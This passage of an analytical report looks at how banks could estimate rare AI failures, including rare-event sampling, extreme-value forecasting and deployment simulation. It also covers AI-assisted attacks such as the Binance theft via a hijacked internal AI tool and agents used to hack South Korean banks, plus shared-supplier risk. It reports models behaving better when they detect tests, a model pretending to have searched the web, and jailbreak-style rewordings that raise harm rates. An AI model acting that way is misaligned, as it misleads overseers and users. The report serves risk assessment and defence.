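Liu and colleagues also widened the definition of harm after collecting the samples, as a bank might do after an incident. On a small story-writing model, reusing the samples from the importance-sampling method gave an estimate 58% too low, because the second model had concentrated on the original kind of failure. Most versions of their own method stayed within about 2% of the correct value.

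The best evidence on estimating much rarer failures comes from *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), which tested a version of importance sampling on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of estimates on the smaller of two models typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. A true rate of 1 in 10 million could therefore be estimated at anywhere from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 160 million. That is impressive for 128 samples per estimate, but the models were small (about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters), and many of the events were as simple as a particular token appearing.

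Yang and colleagues point out that earlier methods, including the one by Angell's team, need examples of the failure in order to set up the second model. A bank may have no examples of the failure it fears most.

Even a perfect estimate applies only to the wording tested. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to produce harm. Rewording often changed the estimated chance of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's rate was below one in a million with the original wording but 19% with the most harmful rewording. Even if the other 24 versions were harmless, the average over all 25 would be nearly 0.8%, and testing only the original wording would miss almost all of that risk.

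### Forecasting from a small test to full volume

A bank can't test every wording its customers will use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk from untested queries with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river records. Each query has its own chance of producing harm, and the method uses a test of, say, 1,000 queries to forecast the highest chance among 100,000.

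The researchers turned each query's chance of harm, p, into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous query. For many kinds of data, extreme value theory predicts that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line at the top end. The worst query in n has a share of about 1/n at or above its score, so

ln(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

Jones's team fitted a line with parameters a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extended it to larger numbers of queries, n. Along this line, each tenfold increase in n divides −ln p by the same factor, where p is the original probability.

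As a simplified example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of causing harm, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. With ten times as many queries, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | Chance of harm from the worst query | |
|---|---|---|
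| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The worst of the 1,000 test queries had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, but the forecast is that full use will include a query that causes harm about once in 60 attempts. The forecast is sensitive to a few test queries. If the worst one had a 1 in 32,000 chance of causing harm, the forecast would be about 1 in 340 instead of 1 in 60.

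Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The largest forecasts they checked covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test.

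Some forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000.

The direction of a forecast's error also matters. An estimate that is too low can hide a real failure, while one that is too high causes false alarms and wastes auditors' time (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026). About 34% of the forecasts by Jones's team were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The bell curve was a poor fit for the few queries that mattered because most of the data lie in the middle of the curve.

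In most of these tests, the researchers measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which software can calculate directly from the model's token probabilities. But many other sentences would do the same harm, so they also ran a smaller test with 10,000 queries that counted any answer containing a key term. It correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst query would cause harm more than half the time. Angell and colleagues later combined the two approaches by feeding importance-sampling estimates into an extreme-value forecast. This worked well, but they forecast from 30% of their queries to the other 70%, a much smaller extrapolation than from a test to a year of use.

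The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same population as the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when that population changes. Criminals seek out gaps, as they did at TD Bank, so a bank would have good reason to distrust a forecast based on last year's ordinary customers.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

A third approach breaks a tiny probability into several larger ones. To reach a very severe failure, a model must first pass through milder ones, and it is easier to measure the chance of each step. If F₁ is a mild failure, F₂ a worse one that always includes F₁, and so on up to Fₘ, then

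P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(Fₘ given Fₘ₋₁)

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applied this to answers that run on far too long. The researchers sent 1,000 random prompts to a model and set the first threshold at the length exceeded by the longest hundred answers, or one in ten. They then made small random changes to the prompts behind those hundred answers and kept a change only if the new answer was still above the threshold. This gave them a new set of 1,000 prompts with long answers, and they used the longest tenth of those answers to set the next threshold in the same way.

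Their run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model from February 2026, shows how the estimate builds up:

| Answer length reached | Chance, given the previous level | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 878 tokens | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,719 tokens | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 8,118 tokens | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 20,000 tokens | 0.335 | 0.000335 |

The run used 3,700 prompts. The same number of plain tests would on average produce only one 20,000-token answer, which is too few to estimate the rate well.

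When the model was set to use less reasoning, about 2.3 prompts in 10,000 led to answers of 6,000 tokens. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 generated 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts. In nearly all of those cases, it used its entire token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible answer.

GPT-5.4's rate is about 39 times Claude Sonnet 4.6's at the same length, but that doesn't mean GPT-5.4 is that much less reliable. The two models ran at different reasoning settings, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the original prompts to Claude before they could produce a long answer.

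The prompts were also nothing like normal messages. The researchers assembled them from random numbers, using another language model's vocabulary as a guide. When they changed that guide, the estimates for the freely downloadable models changed by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore say their figures are meant for comparing models under the same prompts, not for predicting failure rates in use. They confirmed four estimates by plain sampling, but only for failures common enough to make that practical.

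The method's big advantage for a bank that rents its model is that it needs only the model's answers, so the bank could run it without the supplier's help. But it needs failures that come in degrees. An assistant that overpays could do so by £10, £1,000 or £1 million, and those amounts could serve as levels. An assistant that sends money to the wrong account may do everything correctly up to the final step. If so, there is no milder failure to aim for, and the method is no better than plain sampling.

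### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tried a more direct way to make tests resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply. Other models graded these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share showing each kind was the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model was released, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic and compared the results with the forecasts.

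The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Forecast and actual rates were strongly correlated (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

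The replayed conversations also look less like tests, which matters because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of standard tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

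The forecasts were weaker for GPT-5.4, the only release for which the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the results. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did outperform that assumption for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed most, which a bank would most want to know about.

The largest forecasting error was for what the researchers call "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, a 21-fold difference. Most of their large errors arose because the test environment differed from the real one, not because users had started asking different questions. A bank could make similar errors if its test system lacks a live connection that its payments system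 has.

Plain replay is also poor at detecting very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million has only a 10% chance of including. Their own threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000. If the payments assistant in the earlier example made £30 million errors at that rate, they would occur 30 times a month and cost £900 million in total.

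One proposal is to oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling afterwards, which is importance sampling applied to the questions instead of the answers. This would not help with a failure that arises only when the new model gains an ability the old one lacked, because no past conversation would involve that ability.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because a test can't let an unreleased model send real money. The researchers used another model to simulate software tools' replies. On coding tasks inside OpenAI, when the simulating model had access to the original records and files, its replies were so realistic that a model asked to pick out the real run did no better than chance. Payments would need a similar test with copies of a bank's own systems.

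OpenAI now uses the method in its safety reviews before release, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed. The failures appeared during limited internal use, which the company could stop quickly. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before it restored limited use.

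### How much a record without failures can prove

Proving that software is extremely reliable was difficult long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, studied systems such as aircraft controls, some of which must fail less than once in a billion hours. They also named banking among the fields where computer failures can be very costly.

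They asked what a tester should expect after a period without failures. Suppose that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that the tester starts with no opinion about what the rate is. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, it must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

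The formula also works with payments in place of hours. After a year of 12 million payments without a large error, the chance of another clean year is 50%, and the chance of ten more clean years is 12/132, or 9%. To be 95% sure of another clean year, the bank would first need 19 clean years.

Even if an assistant's developers have succeeded ten times out of ten with the same method, that record is not nearly enough evidence for a bank to trust a system that must almost never fail. If the bank had no prior view of the method, the chance that it will succeed again is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure.

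Repairing each fault as it appears also brings diminishing returns, because common faults show up first. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. A repair can introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester has to build up the test record again after each repair.

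They were also sceptical of using two independently written programs to check each other. Experiments had shown that different programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so using the pair is less reliable than their separate failure rates suggest. The same concern applies to a bank that uses one language model to check another, especially if the two were trained on similar data.

Importance sampling avoids part of this argument. Littlewood and Strigini considered what a tester can learn by watching whether a system fails. A tester with a model's weights can also calculate how likely the model was to give answers that it did not give. But this calculation covers one request at a time, and it does not cover requests that nobody thought to test or faults in the software that connects the model to the payment system.

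By 2011, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted this but argued that it only shifted the doubt to whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that judged the results was correct. They also rejected the common claim that they had set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available, and reliability is easier to demonstrate for a simple system than for a complicated one. This favours making a bank's last safeguard a short, fixed rule, because people can check its behaviour far more thoroughly than a language model's.

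### What a bank could use

The four methods differ in how much access they need and in how the experiments recognised a failure.

| Method | Access needed | How the experiments recognised a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | Judge models |
| Extreme-value forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | Token probabilities, or many repeated answers | Set phrases, key terms or multiple-choice answers |
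| Simulation in stages (Eshra and colleagues) | Answers only | Software that measured length and repetition |
| Deployment simulation (Williams and colleagues) | Answers and past conversations | Judge models |

Importance sampling requires access to a model's weights, so a bank that rents a closed model can't run it, though it could ask the supplier to run it on the bank's own prompts. A bank that runs a downloadable model has the weights but still needs staff who can set up the method.

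When failures are very rare, even a judge that seldom makes mistakes can distort the estimate. Suppose serious errors occur once in 10 million payments and the judge wrongly flags one good payment in 10,000. The bank will see about 1,000 false alarms for every real error, and the measured rate will be about 1,000 times too high. A judge that misses real errors is worse, because the missed errors won't appear in the results.

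Payments, however, are easier to judge than conversations. Ordinary software can compare a payment's amount and account number with those in the approved instruction, and it will get nearly every case right. Like any independent recalculation, it has to work from the original record, and it can't tell whether the instruction itself was fraudulent. Banks would still depend on people or judge models to assess investment advice or complaints.

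None of the rare-event experiments used a bank's real customers. This matters because the reliability of any software depends on what people ask it to do. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a language model's reliability in the same way, relative to the mix of tasks it is given in practice.

The closest test on real banking data comes from the Brazilian bank Nubank, which tests its support agent on simulated customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. It helped Nubank build a successor that solved more cases without human help and that customers liked much better.

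Nubank's test was not designed to find rare disasters. By the rule of three, 250 conversations without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 1.2%. The simulated customers also wrote much more than real ones. Only 22% of them used 50 words or fewer in the whole conversation, compared with 89% of real customers. The test also used imitations of the bank's systems, so it could not show what would happen if a real system responded slowly or recorded a change incorrectly.

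These methods are therefore more useful for comparing two versions of an assistant, or for finding failures to fix, than for proving that a £30 million error is rarer than 1 in 10 million. If a bank tests both versions with the same prompts and the same judge, some of the errors in the estimates will cancel out. A bank could also delay a release if the estimated failure rate is high, but it should not remove a limit just because the estimate is low.

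Each estimate also applies only to one version of the model, with its particular instructions and tools. Using simulation, Alcobaça and colleagues developed a new version of their later agent every 4.4 days on average. If a bank changed its live payments assistant that often, each version would handle about 145,000 payments before being replaced. Even if every payment went well, the bank could conclude only that large errors were rarer than about 1 in 48,000, a limit 200 times the rate in the example.

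## The 2026 Binance theft and other attacks involving AI

The tests in the last section are designed for accidental failures. If a payments assistant mishandles one ordinary request in 10 million, a bank may be able to estimate that rate. But an attacker who knows which request causes the failure will send only that request.

### What changes when someone looks for the failure

Suppose an unusual wording makes the assistant skip its check on payments of up to £50,000. Customers use the wording by accident once in 10 million payments, so with 12 million payments a year the bank loses about £60,000 a year. A criminal who discovers the wording and uses it 200 times in an afternoon takes £10 million, as much as the bank would lose to accidents in 167 years. The bank's loss records, though accurate, would have measured only how often customers used the wording by accident.

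The rule of three also works in the attacker's favour. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, 30,000 automated attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success, and the attacker can then repeat it. An attacker who learns from each attempt will need fewer. The bank's best chance is to notice the failed ones. If each attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of alerting the bank, which then shuts the attacker out, the chance that the attacker succeeds first is

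(1/10,000) / (1/10,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 9%

That protection disappears if the attacker can practise on a copy of the same model somewhere else.

Attackers also make the formula for expected loss, frequency times average severity, unreliable. It assumes that the two are unrelated, but an attacker picks the largest payments within reach. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names, simulated harm from AI agents whose failures become more likely and more severe together. Ignoring that link understated the expected loss by a factor of 2.1 and the tail by a factor of 210. The simulation used illustrative inputs, so the exact factors mean little, but the gap between them suggests that an attacker affects the tail much more than the average.

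A bank also cannot easily estimate the link from experience, since past frequencies are "exactly what a competent adversary works to invalidate". In the paper's model, the worst case was a moderate campaign against several weaknesses at once, because it did the most harm for the attacker's effort. The largest theft of 2026 looked much like such a campaign.

### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They moved it in about 20 minutes, according to *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026). The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), but North Korea denies the accusation.

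Binance published an incident report on 3 November, which Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarised:

- **June:** The attackers got into an engineer's computer. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials.
- **September:** They deceived a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, with a series of fake interviews.
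- **20 October:** They used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two more developers.
- **29 October:** They emptied the exchange's online wallets.

The June breach was a near miss, and Binance responded sensibly. But by the time it replaced the computer, the attackers had learned what the engineer worked on and with whom. A repair after an accident usually leaves a firm safer than before, but an attacker keeps whatever a failed attack revealed. The firm therefore also has to work out what the attacker learned and protect the people that information concerns.

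The thieves took about $315 million a minute, roughly 30 times the rate at which Knight Capital lost money. If that rate was constant, halting withdrawals after five minutes would still have left a loss of $1.6 billion.

The largest earlier theft the FBI had linked to the group was about $1.5 billion, from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. An exchange that planned for a repeat of that theft would have planned for less than a quarter of Binance's loss. According to Greig, the analysis firm Chainalysis put the average reported loss in a North Korean attack at $50 million in 2021 and $185 million in 2026. It put the total for those six years at more than $13 billion, and the Binance theft would be nearly half of that.

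Binance was lucky that some of the stolen assets were stablecoins, tokens tied to the dollar whose issuers can freeze them. Roberts (2026) reports in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* that Tether, Circle and Coinbase froze about $2.5 billion, leaving about $3.8 billion to cover. By 3 November, the total frozen or intercepted had reached $2.85 billion, or 45% of the amount stolen. Binance promised to cover all customer losses and drew on its reserve funds to do so.

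### Did AI make the theft possible?

Security experts who spoke to Bloomberg believed that the attackers may have used AI to research their targets, find weaknesses and manipulate employees. They pointed to the complexity and precision of recent attacks, according to *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026). Nobody has confirmed this. Roberts found no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack, but thought its speed suggested that the thieves were at least using AI to improve their methods.

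Speed is weak evidence that an AI agent was involved, though, because ordinary software is fast too. After the theft, the money moved through about 12,000 wallets, a new one every 25 seconds, which comes to about three and a half days of continuous transfers. Tom Robinson of Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, thought this was probably ordinary automation under human oversight rather than an AI agent.

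Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He says the only new element was that the attackers used the victim's own AI against it. The other steps, he says, were familiar forms of deception and theft, and "none of it required a model".

Segal's reading has better support, because Binance itself reported the hijacked tool, while the attackers' use of AI is inferred. But the attackers destroyed many of their traces, so a lack of evidence about their methods is less informative than usual. Segal also shows only that people *could* have done the rest without AI, which may still have let them do it faster or against more targets. It is also unclear whether the attackers could have reached the last two developers without Binance's tool, so the tool's importance is uncertain too.

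Either way, the case affects how a bank should list its AI risks. An internal assistant that never handles payments can be as dangerous as the payment and lending systems a bank would naturally list first, if it has access to the computers of people who do handle payments.

### An exchange is not a bank

Whoever controls a crypto wallet can send its contents anywhere without another institution's help, whereas a large bank payment usually passes through other institutions, any of which may stop it. In February 2016, hackers sent 35 fraudulent orders for about $951 million from the account that Bangladesh's central bank held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York Fed executed five of them, and the thieves got away with $81 million. US prosecutors later blamed North Korea for that theft as well.

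Thieves would therefore find it hard to take $6.3 billion from a bank in 20 minutes. Instant payments weaken this protection because they leave other institutions almost no time to react, but banks generally cap the size of these payments.

A bank is more fragile in other respects. Binance stopped withdrawals and had reopened by the end of that weekend. A bank that locked out its depositors for several days might face a run as soon as it reopened, as the withdrawals from Silicon Valley Bank suggest. A $3.8 billion loss would also be large for a bank, equal to more than five years of operational losses for the average large US bank in McLemore and Mihov's sample.

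Roberts argues that crypto companies usually have excellent security, so attackers who can rob Binance can also find targets among banks. Banks also employ engineers who look for new jobs and use internal AI tools, so it is convincing that attackers could get in, but less convincing that they could get the money out.

### The intrusions at South Korean banks

The evidence that attackers used AI is much stronger for a series of intrusions in South Korea that came to light on 30 September 2026. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) calls them the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Early reports said at least 68,000 people were affected at seven institutions. By 14 October, the known attacks had exposed about 100,000 records at 16 firms, including four banks, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms,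 expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). The records included names, contact details and national identity numbers, but regulators had found no sign that account or card numbers had leaked.

The US security firm CrowdStrike linked the attacks on South Korean banks to a suspect who may be a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province. The suspect used ARTEX, a Chinese AI agent for testing security, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). CrowdStrike recovered records of the AI sessions, but nobody has produced similar evidence for the Binance theft.

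Adam Meyers, who leads the CrowdStrike team, answered "All of it" when asked what AI had enabled this fairly unskilled attacker to do (Moon, 2026, *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*). He also said that the attacks succeeded because the systems were badly protected. Both can be true, since AI lets more people attempt an attack and weak security lets more of the attempts succeed. A bank that counts past attacks will miss the increase in attempts, because the count comes from a time when fewer people had the skill.

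At several firms the attacker got in through supporting systems used by employees or loan brokers rather than through the core banking platform. Meyers pointed out that firms that tested only the central system would have left the others exposed. TD Bank had the same problem with money laundering, where the largest risk was in what the checks did not cover.

Regulators examined 555 financial firms and found security deficiencies at 130 of them, or 23.4%. That is a comfortable majority without any, but an attacker with cheap automated tools can try many firms. The chance that ten firms picked at random include at least one with a deficiency is

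1 − 0.766^10 ≈ 93%

Not every deficiency lets an attacker in, so the chance of a successful intrusion is lower. But if an attacker doesn't care which firm to rob, their chance of success depends on the weakest firms, not the average one.

### How supervisors responded

South Korea's Financial Services Commission plans reforms that would make chief executives and boards more accountable for security. To let financial firms use AI in their defences, the authorities are also considering looser network-separation rules, which keep firms' internal systems apart from outside networks (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). AI defences may well be worth having, but the Binance theft shows that each new internal tool is something else an attacker might take over.

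Unnamed sources told Reuters that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have asked banks whether they use Chinese-developed AI, whether they use agents in cyber defence and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The sources also said that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, had already warned the G20 about the most advanced AI models in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*.

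The emphasis on recovery makes sense if banks can't predict the attack, because a bank that can restore its systems in a day needs to know less about how it will lose them. But recovery plans do little about money that has already gone. Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention works against irreversible harm, for example never giving an agent the power to take the harmful action. Their proof assumes that no reviewer can stop the action in time. If reviewers would catch it in 80% of cases, review removes 80% of that risk, and prevention is no longer the only option. The result therefore applies to a payment that leaves in seconds, but not to one that waits for approval.

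### The thin record of failures by banks' own AI

None of these cases is a loss that a bank's own AI caused by mistake. There are few public reports of such losses or near misses in 2025 and 2026. Nagaraj and Lee name the lack of incident data as the main obstacle to putting real numbers into their models. Segal thought the Binance theft was the first large incident to publicly raise even the narrower question of what attackers can do with a victim's AI tools. Reuters has also linked rogue OpenAI agents to a breach at Hugging Face, but Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models, not a financial firm.

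The small number of known cases is weak evidence of how often failures happen. Large US banks report losses confidentially, under categories such as fraud or processing errors that may not show whether AI was involved. Near misses may not appear in those reports at all. If banks had 20 serious near misses with AI in two years, and each had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would be a 36% chance (0.95^20) that the public heard of none.

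Another reason is that few firms yet give their agents broad autonomy, so most banks' AI has had few chances to lose a large sum by itself. The record will become more informative as banks give agents more authority, but learning this way will cost them money.

### Twenty banks and one supplier

So far, each failure has been confined to one bank. But banks increasingly rent AI models from the same few suppliers, so one fault can affect many banks at once.

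Suppose 20 banks each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in any year. If each has its own system and the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 fail in the same year is 0.01^20, or 1 in 10^40. If they all depend on one supplier and fail only when it fails, that chance is 1%.

| | Independent failures | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
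| Years with no failure | 81.8% | 99% |
| Years with one failure | 16.5% | Never |
| Years with two or more failures | 1.7% | 1% |
| Years in which all 20 fail | 1 in 10^40 | 1 in 100 |
| 99% value at risk | 2 banks | 0 banks |
| 99% expected shortfall | 2.1 banks | 20 banks |

The average is the same, and each bank's own risk is 1% in both cases, so no single bank could tell the difference from its own risk. The shared system even looks safer most of the time, with a 90% chance of going ten years without any failure, compared with 13% for the independent systems. As in the earlier examples, expected shortfall captures the rare large failure that value at risk misses.

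Twenty failures at once are also likely to do more than twenty times the harm of one. Customers can often use another bank when their own bank's payment system stops, but if all 20 systems stop, wages and bills go unpaid, and the banks all need the same engineers and emergency funding.

Using more suppliers reduces the risk of a failure that affects every bank at once. With four independent suppliers serving five banks each, at least one supplier fails in about 4% of years, but all four fail together only once in 100 million years. If the four have built their products on the same underlying model, a fault in that model can still affect all 20 banks, and a bank may not know that the suppliers share a model unless it asks.

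### Do common models make the financial system riskier?

According to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that common data, speed and strategic complementarities make crises involving AI faster and more severe. Strategic complementarity means that each firm gains by doing what the others do. If 20 banks' models read the same bad news about a bond, each bank gains by selling before the others push the price down. With AI, a sell-off that once took days could take minutes. The paper also lists reports by the Bank of England, the Financial Stability Board, the International Monetary Fund and the international body of securities regulators that treat concentration and correlated behaviour as threats to stability.

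Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how alike models are. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that simply followed the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They then measured how far the remainders moved together. If N models each have a variance of σ² in this remainder, and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average is

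(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second, so the variance can't fall below about 0.010. It was 0.021 for a single model and would be about 0.0106 for 20 such models, ten times what it would be if they were independent.

More capable models also behaved more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. This suggests that a bank may not gain much diversity by changing supplier. The evidence is limited because the 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model affects six pairs.

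Similarity in calm conditions may also be a poor guide to similarity in a crisis. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) distinguishes models that make the same forecasts from models that represent the market in the same way. Models that share a representation may make different forecasts on ordinary days and still fail together under stress. Nagaraj and Lee show that even agents with entirely different models can create a common risk if they rely more on each other's behaviour when conditions are bad.

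Ross and colleagues also found the best evidence on the other side. In a simulated market, prices followed an asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The models' agreement was useful because they agreed on something correct. The researchers then told every model, in the same false commentary, that the asset was worth 25–30% less than its fair-value signal showed. When all the traders were language models, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline, and the share of orders that pushed the price the right way fell from 100% to between 42% and 68%, depending on the model.

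Widespread use of the same models may therefore make markets steadier on most days but much less steady on a few, which is the pattern of tail risk. The false commentary was extreme, since it was unanimous and constant and told the models how to trade. But an attacker who wanted to move a market would try to create these conditions, and would need to fool only one kind of model.

A shared supplier may also be more reliable than the systems it replaces. In South Korea, security deficiencies were relatively common among electronic payment and online investment firms, and some of these firms might be safer using a specialist's system than their own. A large supplier can also fix a fault for all its customers at once. If a shared supplier failed in only 0.1% of years, while the separate systems of 20 banks would each fail in 1%, sharing would cut the average number of banks affected from 0.2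 to 0.02 a year. Sharing would then be better overall unless a failure did more than ten times as much harm to each bank when all 20 failed together.

Attackers can reduce that advantage. If a weakness costs $1 million to find and is worth $200,000 at each bank, attacking one bank's own system loses money, but a weakness shared by 20 banks is worth $4 million. Nagaraj and Lee show that a shared model becomes a more attractive target as more firms adopt it, provided that the attacker's potential gain grows with the number of firms and the cost of the attack doesn't. If the extra attacks raised the supplier's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.5% a year, sharing would be worse overall if a joint failure did more than twice as much harm to each bank as a failure at that bank alone. A bank choosing a supplier has little reason to consider the added risk, because most of it falls on the other 19.

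## Why human reviewers miss rare errors

Many banks plan to have a person approve anything important that an AI system does. How much this protects them depends on how often people catch rare errors. Two Citigroup payments show that several people in a row can miss a huge error.

### Two payments at Citigroup

In August 2020 Citibank was the agent that passed loan payments from the cosmetics company Revlon to its lenders. It meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest but sent about $894 million, most of it the bank's own money, which paid off the loan three years early.

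The trial court's February 2021 ruling, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, describes how this happened. To pay the interest, staff had to enter it in the loan software as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal account. The diversion worked only if they set three fields to that account. One person entered the payment, a second checked it and a third, more senior person approved it, and all of them believed that setting one field was enough. The software warned them that money would leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount, and they were expecting the interest to leave.

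Citibank noticed the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned about $385 million, but ten investment managers refused to return about $500 million, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022). The debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so they had received three to five times what their loans were worth. The trial court let them keep the money, but an appeals court reversed the decision in September 2022 (Courthouse News, *Citibank wins $500 million at Second Circuit*). All ten managers settled that December, more than two years after the mistake (Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020) tracks the case).

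Three reviewers are much safer than one only if their mistakes are largely independent. If each misses 10% of errors independently, only one error in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 5% of errors come from a misunderstanding that all three share, they will miss all of those, and the combined miss rate rises to about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. A fourth reviewer with the same training would barely lower it.

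The second payment was an internal credit in April 2024. *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) reports that Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times reported that an employee had used a rarely needed backup screen on which the amount field came pre-filled with 15 zeros. That employee and a second one missed the error. A third found it 90 minutes after it posted, and the bank took several hours to reverse it. Citigroup told regulators about the near miss, according to CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*.

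No money left the bank, and Citigroup said its other controls would have stopped any from leaving. This is believable because the $81 trillion credit was about 540 times the bank's market value, but a mistaken credit of $81 million would have tested those controls better.

### Comparing AI with the people it replaces

In an internal report, Citigroup counted 10 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 in 2023, or about one a month. If none of the 23 caused a real loss, the share of such errors that do could still be as high as about one in eight, by the rule of three.

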